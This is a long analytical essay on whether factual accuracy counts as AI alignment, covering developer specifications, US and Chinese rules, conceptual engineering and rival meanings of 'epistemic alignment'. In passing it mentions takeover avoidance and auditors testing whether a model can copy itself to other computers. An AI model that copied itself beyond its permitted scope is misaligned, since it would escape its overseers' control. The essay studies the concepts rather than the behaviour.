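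AI systems can also corrupt the reference. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent preparing a report on market sentiment. The agent finds a fictional story on social media about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news, and other systems spread the report. Someone who checks the claim will now find several sources that agree, and a conflict policy that trusts the majority of sources would mark the story as true.

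Defenders of a factual standard can reply that most claims people care about aren't like this. Every sensible reference lists the same winners for the 2023 Nobel Prizes, so it hardly matters who chose the reference. For the rest, Kazeev and Phan propose in *Position* that a disagreement counts as a legitimate difference of value only if no external benchmark makes one side straightforwardly correct. By this test, whether road injuries rose is a factual question, but whether the town should spend more on roads than on schools isn't.

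Some apparent disputes also disappear once someone supplies the missing context. Kazeev and Phan give the example of a user who asks whether a contract is enforceable without naming a country. If the assistant assumes American law instead of asking which country the user means, its answer may be true in Ohio but false where the user lives.

Where the evidence is incomplete, a calibrated model can help the reader by stating its confidence in each answer, but someone still has to choose who judges whether the answers are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 disputed questions about history, each with 70% confidence. One panel of historians marks 70 of the answers correct, and a second panel, which gives more weight to other archives, marks 40 correct. The model is perfectly calibrated under the first panel's marking but 30 percentage points overconfident under the second's.

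The objection therefore succeeds for a minority of questions, including many of the most important political ones. Where it succeeds, a model can often do better by describing the state of the evidence than by picking a side or giving every view equal weight. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. They also want systems to explain why a debate exists, for example because data are missing or people interpret them differently, and to recognise a firm scientific consensus even when a vocal fringe rejects it. A system can be right or wrong about all of this, so it is still a factual standard.

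Human consensus may not remain a suitable reference if AI systems come to know more than people in some field. Marchal and colleagues expect that evaluators would then judge the process behind a conclusion, such as whether the reasoning is consistent and whether anyone could test the result. They suggest that a system should be able to state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. An evaluator could then look for those conditions without first knowing the right answer.

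### When accuracy doesn't decide what to say

Even if everyone agreed on the facts, someone would still have to decide which ones a model should present. Marchal and colleagues describe people as having several goals for their own knowledge, and these can conflict. A student may want a quick answer now and a deep understanding by the end of the year. An assistant could serve the first goal by turning the student's notes into a finished essay, or the second by asking what the student thinks of the structure, and it could be accurate either way.

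The goals of individuals can also conflict with those of society. In another of their examples, a user sincerely wants to explore the theory that the earth is flat. An assistant following this wish might describe the theory's internal logic, main proponents and the evidence they offer, without passing judgement. This might satisfy the user's curiosity but could also make the theory look more respectable. The researchers suggest that an assistant add the wider context by default and leave control with the user, except for a few fixed limits, such as refusing to produce content that poses a clear and immediate risk to public health.

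Society has no single set of goals for knowledge either. Some people want almost unlimited free speech, others want limits on harmful speech, and standards of evidence and authority differ between cultures. Marchal and colleagues therefore seek agreement on procedure instead. At a minimum, they want systems that supply knowledge to be transparent, accountable, open to revision and not controlled by a single owner.

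A procedure like this could help people accept the choice of a reference and would make errors easier to correct, but it can't guarantee that the reference is right. The flat-earth case also shows the limits of a broad definition of alignment. The assistant can describe what believers think without asserting any of it, so both the uncritical tour and the version with added context would pass a test of factual accuracy. Anyone who thinks one of them is better aligned has to appeal to something else, such as the likely effect on readers.

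### What developers require

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave. Both companies discuss honesty at length in these documents, but they mostly ask that a model's statements match what it believes or knows.

Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, defines being "truthful" as sincerely asserting only what Claude believes to be true. Evans and colleagues would call this honesty. The assistant that believes the misprint would meet the requirement. Askell and Carlsmith don't include honesty among their absolute rules, called hard constraints, but they want it to work almost like one, and they rule out even white lies.

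They also state that Claude's confidence should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with "official scientific or government bodies". In Liu and colleagues' terms, this is a conflict policy that puts evidence above authority. It protects users when an official body is wrong. But it depends on how well Claude weighs the evidence, and a developer still needs an outside reference to check that.

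The context of a question can determine what counts as an accurate answer. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude may explain its meaning without adding that the cards can't predict anything, because it's clear from context that Claude is answering within the practice of tarot. The user can still ask what Claude thinks of tarot. Askell and Carlsmith urge more care with alternative medicine, but mainly because of the risk of harm, not for reasons of honesty.

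Businesses that build products on Claude may rename it or have it decline certain topics, but they may not have it give users false information that could deceive them. This rule would forbid the developer's order in the dosage case. The guidance on politics explicitly calls for Claude to be factually accurate and comprehensive on sensitive topics, and to try to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. The guidance doesn't specify who decides whether a consensus exists, so in practice this too is left to Claude and the people who train it.

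OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a reorganisation around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI treats faithfulness to intent as the foundation. Honesty and transparency mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. All three concern the model itself, so this value, too, is closer to honesty and calibration than to factual accuracy. Accuracy may come under care, which includes doing work that people can rely on.

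The revision seems to have changed the Model Spec's arrangement more than its substance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. An earlier version, from February 2025, had a section headed "Seek the truth together", according to OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Do not lie" at the user level, below the platform-level rules that nobody outside OpenAI could override.

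These documents describe what developers aim for. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Askell and Carlsmith also warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

Both companies base their rules on what a model believes, so they don't have to name an authority on every subject. Askell and Carlsmith don't treat ignorance as dishonesty, but they still think knowledge matters for safety. They trace most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of the wisdom to act well on either, and they want Claude to have good values, knowledge and wisdom.

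### What governments require

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which sets conditions for the language models that US federal agencies buy. Under its principle of "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis. It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A second principle requires ideological neutrality.

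This goes further than either developer's rule, since a model that sincerely repeats a misprint isn't truthful in the ordinary sense. But the order names no reference source and has no rule for when sources conflict. The complaint in its opening that an AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures concerns a matter of record, but its description of "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an ideological dogma is a political judgement. An agency enforcing the principle on a disputed subject would have to decide for itself which sources count as reliable.

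In its December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office relied largely on documents that agencies were to obtain from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. It also told agencies to make sure users could report answers that broke the principles. A purchasing office can manage this, but the approach lets vendors and whoever handles the complaints choose the reference for judging what is accurate.

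China's rules apply to services offered to the public. A draft of April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate. The final Interim Measures, which took effect that August, call on providers to take effective steps to make content more accurate and reliable. This rule is easier to obey, because no provider could have guaranteed that all its content was true. The same measures ban false and harmful information and require content to uphold "core socialist values". Providers must therefore meet both a factual standard and a political one, and the measures don't specify what to do if an accurate answer violates the political one. Separate rules, in effect since September 2025, require labels on AI-generated content. These labels show where the content came from but not whether it is true.

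### Silence and compelled falsehood

Laws can restrict what a model says in two ways, and Kazeev and Phan treat them very differently. Some laws require a model to leave something out. Their example is the European "right to be forgotten", which can require search services to remove certain results about a person. They count such gaps as strategic incompleteness, which their standard of honesty would normally forbid, but they accept that companies will comply. The honest way to comply is to read the law as narrowly as it allows and tell the user that a legal requirement affected the answer. If the law forbids telling the user, as a gag order might, the developer can publish a general account of the kinds of legal limits it applies in each country.

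Other laws may compel a model to assert something false. Often the model can decline to discuss the subject instead. If the law requires it to speak, no answer is both lawful and accurate, so the developer has to obey or leave the market. Kazeev and Phan observe that developers have done both.

Declining to answer may be harder than this suggests. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued technical requirements that include a bank of test questions a service should not refuse, covering subjects such as the country's political system and history. The service may decline at most 5% of them. The requirements don't dictate a false answer to any of these questions, but they limit how far a provider can avoid difficult subjects.

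Whether an omission becomes a false statement also depends on wording. Suppose regulators fined four companies last year and a court order forbids an assistant to name one of them. If a user asks which companies were fined and the assistant presents the other three as the complete list, it has said something false, even if it meant only to leave out a name. If it introduces them as "companies I can name", the list is accurate, and the user has a reason to look elsewhere for others.

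## Separate names for separate kinds of alignment

Developers and governments write rules about factual statements without agreeing on whether accuracy is part of alignment. More evidence about models may not settle this, because people can agree on everything a model did and still disagree about the definition. They can instead ask which meaning of "alignment" would be most useful. A middle position separates factual accuracy from motives, as the narrow definition does, but gives it its own name, such as "epistemic alignment" ("epistemic" means "related to knowledge").

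### Choosing a concept by its purpose

Philosophers call this approach conceptual engineering, which Herman Cappelen describes as "assessing and improving our representational devices". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply it to the term "AI safety", asking what purposes the concept should serve and then which version serves those purposes best.

One proposal gives the concept of AI safety two purposes: it should explain why typical AI safety research projects belong to one field, and adopting it should help to reduce harm from AI systems. Under the proposed definition, research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce such harm. The alternatives considered are a definition that covers only catastrophic harm from future systems and one that covers only work using the methods of safety engineering.

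Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to the catastrophic version mainly because it separates problems with a common cause. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they were trained on, so it makes little sense to put only one of these problems inside the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think that funders and policymakers neglect useful work when a concept leaves it out. But they don't want the concept to be as broad as possible, because they doubt that anything would unify the field if it included projects that don't aim to reduce harm.

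The argument about neglect is weaker than it looks. It relies on comparing imagined research communities, each organised around a different definition of alignment. In the community organised around the proposed definition, people rank projects by how much harm each should prevent, so the community does well at preventing harm almost by assumption. The comparison doesn't show whether a new definition would make real funders behave this way.

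One could argue similarly for including accuracy in alignment, because flattery and fabrication share causes in training. Those shared causes are a good reason to study the two failures together. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI companies shouldn't have separate ethics and safety teams, and by the same reasoning a company might merge its hallucination and alignment teams.

But they discuss "AI safety" as the name of a field, while "alignment" also names a property that a system can have. A field can be broad without much trouble. A road safety institute can study both drunk driving and icy bridges, but a breathalyser should measure only alcohol. So their reasoning supports a broad field more than a broad property. It also weakens one motive for broadening "alignment", because wrong answers about medicines harm people, so work on them already counts as AI safety under their definition.

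### How researchers use the word

Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that a concept too far from ordinary usage changes the subject. Anyone defining alignment therefore needs to know how people use the word now. The best count of current uses comes from Esra Dönmez and Agnieszka Falenska's *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, the review that found 17 papers treating alignment as reliability in conversation.

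They started with 37,260 English abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. Of these, 1,089 contained at least two keywords, such as "alignment", "moral" or "preferences". They then used software to group the papers by topic and dropped groups that were clearly about something else, which left 790. Three people read the titles and abstracts and found 497 about alignment. Of those, 281 concerned text and had what the researchers call a sociotechnical focus, meaning they dealt with how AI ought to behave in society.

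Of the 281 papers, 17 (about 6%) concern factual reliability and consistency. The largest group, with 75 papers, treats alignment as satisfying people's preferences, usually as recorded in ratings. Another 45 concern bias and fairness, and 32 concern safety constraints such as refusing harmful requests.

The count of 17 papers is only a rough guide to how many researchers include accuracy in alignment. Software sorted the papers by the words in their abstracts, so a paper that treats truth as one aim among several could easily be in another group. Dönmez and Falenska also dropped some topics, including medical language processing, where factual errors matter a great deal. Some of the 17 papers may not belong in the count, because they try to make a model's answers match its internal state, which is closer to honesty than to accuracy.

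When the three readers labelled what each paper was trying to align, they most often chose "underspecified", the label for abstracts that didn't make this clear. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues had made a related complaint in *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023), comparing "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term with no fixed meaning that can unite people because each group supplies its own. Almost everyone can support aligning AI with human values as long as nobody specifies which values or whose.

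Researchers have to resolve the vagueness when they collect data, because someone has to tell the raters what to look for. Kirk and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report two decisions. One is whether raters judge a general quality, such as which answer is better, or a named trait, such as honesty. The other is whether the researchers impose a single meaning of that quality or let raters apply their own. For the maximum dose of a medicine, a developer would want a named trait with an imposed meaning, since a rater who thinks a dangerous dose is safe is wrong. For politeness, the developer might want to learn how raters disagree. If raters only choose the better answer, the developer can't tell whether they chose it for its accuracy or its tone.

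Calling the term "empty" overstates the problem, because Christiano's definition and Task Reliability both clearly classify the assistant that learned a misprint, but in opposite ways. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes the problem better. It argues that "alignment" has several meanings at once, and that different audiences hear different ones. The public hears a promise of moral harmony between AI and people, while developers commit themselves only to narrow technical measures and can retreat to those when challenged. The paper calls this "glosslighting". It doesn't require an intention to deceive, because a speaker who sincerely means the technical sense still benefits when the public hears the moral one.

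### The epistemic alignment problem

A qualified term might remove this ambiguity. In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, Boge models epistemic alignment on value alignment, the problem of making a system's objectives match human values. In epistemic alignment, the objectives of systems that scientists use in research should match what the research ultimately seeks, which may be truth, knowledge or understanding depending on the project. Boge calls these final values. Simplicity and predictive accuracy are instrumental values, worth having because they tend to lead to the final ones.

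Misalignment has two levels. At level one, researchers knowingly give a system an objective that differs from the final value. Boge's example is AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shape a protein folds into. Its training rewarded predicted shapes close to the real ones, and the objective didn't require information about how folding happens. Biologists also want to know which forces shape a protein and how it folds so quickly, so an accurate prediction gives them only part of what they want.

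Boge doesn't find this very worrying. The predictions are valuable knowledge in themselves, and there is some evidence that AlphaFold2 also picked up information about the physics of folding.

At level two, the mismatch is accidental. Particle physicists trained a type of neural network called an autoencoder to compress and then rebuild images of particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. They expected a network trained on ordinary jets to rebuild unusual ones badly, so a bad reconstruction could be a sign of unknown physics. Early results looked promising, but when a team led by Thorben Finke trained the network on the unusual jets and tested it on the ordinary ones, it could no longer detect anomalies. The unusual images had generally been more complex, and a network that had learned to rebuild complex images could rebuild simple ones too.

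The team traced the fault to the training objective, the mean squared error, which averages

(*x* − *x̂*)²

over all the pixels, where *x* is a pixel's real brightness and *x̂* is its brightness in the reconstruction. If a pixel of brightness 100 comes out as 90, it adds 100 to the total before averaging. A faint pixel of brightness 5 that disappears completely adds only 25. The network therefore gained most by getting the bright pixels right, whether or not this helped anyone to find new physics. Boge considers level two the serious problem because researchers may believe for a long time that they are gaining knowledge when they aren't.

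Epistemic alignment in this sense is quite different from factual accuracy. AlphaFold2 is misaligned at level one despite its accurate predictions. The term applies to the objectives of research systems, so it doesn't cover an assistant that gives a patient the wrong dose.

### Alignment for science and alignment of knowledge

Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, also start from the aims of science but propose a wider programme. Its technical part asks AI systems to meet five norms:

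- traceability: a chain of reasoning connects each claim to evidence
- coherence: results fit established knowledge or draw attention to the conflict
- verifiability: people can check results against nature
- calibration: stated uncertainty is accurate
- intelligibility: scientists can question the results and reason with them

Accuracy isn't on the list, although verifiability and calibration help people find errors. A system that made correct predictions by an opaque process would fail on traceability. Thais and colleagues accept this result because they think science aims at human understanding, which correct answers alone don't provide.

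The other part of the programme concerns institutions such as peer review and the training of young scientists. Thais and colleagues cite an analysis that found more than 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A better model would have invented fewer, but reviewers could also have caught them. Neither the narrow nor the broad definition of alignment draws attention to that remedy.

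They consider the objection that general alignment would be enough for science, and answer that standards differ between fields. For example, chemists can verify a result by repeating an experiment, while astronomers can't rerun a supernova and have to compare independent lines of evidence.

*Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to including factual accuracy in alignment. The paper describes alignment along three dimensions: competence, transience and audience. Competence covers the knowledge, skills and behaviours a model needs to be useful for its purpose. An assistant that gives the wrong dose lacks knowledge, so on this view correcting the misprint is alignment work, though of a different kind from teaching the assistant to be polite.

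Transience separates what holds in general, such as the law of gravitation, from what depends on a time or place, such as who is in a building now. A maximum dose that regulators changed last week is arguably closer to the second kind. Varshney and colleagues suggest further training for general matters and adjustment at the time of use for the rest, so a developer might do better to have the assistant look up the current maximum than to retrain it after each change. Audience ranges from one user to everyone.

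### Rival meanings of "epistemic alignment"

Other researchers use "epistemic alignment" for something else again. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, mean a match between how a user wants to receive knowledge and how a system delivers it. They describe each side with a profile

*E* = ⟨*r*, *p*, *t*⟩,

where *r* runs from 0, for avoiding false information above all, to 1, for covering as much as possible. The other two entries represent preferences between possible answers and wishes for aids such as citations. A problem exists when the distance between the user's profile and the system's exceeds some threshold. A patient who wants no guesses might have an *r* of 0.1, and an assistant that always names a dose might have 0.9. The assistant could be misaligned with this patient and well aligned with a quiz player.

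*The Polite Liar* (2025) calls a model epistemically aligned when it expresses as much confidence as its evidence supports, which is close to calibration. Marchal and colleagues describe alignment with the goals that people and societies have for their knowledge. "Epistemic alignment" and similar terms have thus taken on at least four meanings in about two years.

The misprint shows how far the proposals differ:

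| Proposal | What should match what | Is the misprint a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Boge | A research system's objective and the aim of the research | Outside its scope |
| Thais and colleagues | AI in science and the norms of science | Outside its scope |
| Clark and colleagues | How a system delivers knowledge and how the user wants it | Not by itself |
| *The Polite Liar* | A model's confidence and its evidence | Only if the evidence was too weak |
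| Varshney and colleagues | What a model knows and what its purpose requires | Yes |

Most existing meanings of "epistemic alignment" don't include factual accuracy. Using the term for factual accuracy would give it another meaning, and the phrase "factual accuracy" is clearer.

### Saying what is aligned, and to what

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński propose a rule that doesn't depend on any one qualifier. Alignment is a relation between two things, they point out, so researchers should say what they want to align and what standard it should meet. For Takeover Avoidance, the thing to align is what a future, very capable system optimises for, while for Task Reliability it is the measurable behaviour of a present model. Two researchers who both claim progress on "alignment" may therefore be talking about different things to align as well as different standards.

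They also want researchers to use a qualified term when studying a stand-in for their real concern. A researcher worried about a future AI takeover can't yet experiment on the systems that might attempt it, so they might instead test whether a current model has desirable preferences. If the researcher calls this "preference alignment", critics can accept the result and still doubt that we can learn much about takeovers from it.

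For factual accuracy, the rule would replace "the model is aligned" with something like "the model's answers about maximum doses match the manufacturers' leaflets of 1 December 2026". This statement also names the source to check the answers against, which a general promise of accuracy does not. Dönmez and Falenska recommend also stating whom the alignment is for. In the case of the developer who orders a false answer, this would show that the model serves the developer and not the patient.

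### Three tests

A good term should separate failures that need different remedies. The narrow definition separates motives from everything else, but it groups ignorance and poor calculation together under capability. The broad definition separates less, because an assistant that needs the leaflet and one that needs a different reward both count as misaligned. A developer who learns only that a model is misaligned in this sense doesn't know what to fix. Großmann warns that "misalignment" can become a catch-all explanation for failure.

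Qualified terms meet this test best when they reflect real differences in method. Varshney and colleagues report that models often learn knowledge best from many questions and answers about the material, skills from repeated examples, and behaviours from people's preferences combined with realistic scenarios. Terms and remedies still don't match exactly, because some remedies work on more than one kind of failure.

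A term should also match existing usage closely enough that people understand it, and no option is clearly best on this count. The narrow definition is well established among people who worry about advanced AI, but many of the 75 papers on satisfying preferences don't consider what a model is trying to do. The broad definition fits the 17 papers on reliability and the common formula of helpful, honest and harmless. Großmann notes that recent working definitions from OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, class unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, whether or not it does harm. People could still dispute whether these definitions cover honest mistakes, which are also unintended. Qualified terms can follow usage in each area, but most readers won't know them.

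Finally, people outside the field should be able to tell what a claim of alignment covers. If LaCroix and colleagues are right about how the public understands the word, the narrow sense would mislead people, since a customer told that a medical assistant is "aligned" probably wouldn't guess that this concerns only its motives. Their argument is philosophical, and a survey of customers would be a better test. The broad sense may be closer to what the customer expects, but a developer who used it would be promising more than any developer can deliver, and the customer still wouldn't learn which facts anyone checked.

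The same problem affects law. Jha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing the different ideals behind the phrase. They worry that auditors could test whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the concern was bias against a group of people. An auditor could also confirm that a model follows instructions without checking whether its factual claims are true. A requirement that specified the behaviour and the standard would prevent this.

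### When the qualifier disappears

The obvious objection to the middle position is that people won't stick to it and will keep adding qualifiers. Jha and colleagues list thick, collective, socioaffective, decolonial and bidirectional alignment, and there are also epistemic and scientific alignment. Readers who have to look up each term may be no better off than if they had to guess what plain "alignment" means.

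Qualifiers also get lost. *The Polite Liar* defines "epistemic alignment" and a few sentences later describes a satisfied user who trusts a fabrication as "a failure of alignment", with no adjective. LaCroix and colleagues cite a well-known paper on getting language models to write out intermediate steps. It left open whether the models were really "reasoning", in quotation marks, but its title includes the phrase "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". If careful researchers drop their qualifiers within a single paper, advertisers are unlikely to keep them. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra already summarized a set of separate test results as "aligned".

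The objection is strong against names that contain "alignment", because dropping "epistemic" from "epistemic alignment" leaves a larger claim than the evidence supports. It is weaker against "factual accuracy", "honesty" and "calibration", which can't be shortened to "aligned". These terms also have fewer meanings than "epistemic alignment", though developers have broadened "honesty" to include accuracy.

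Plain names give buyers something specific to ask for, though a company can still advertise its product as aligned without mentioning accuracy. A hospital, for example, could require an assistant to match the current leaflets on at least 999 of 1,000 dosage questions chosen by the hospital's own pharmacists.
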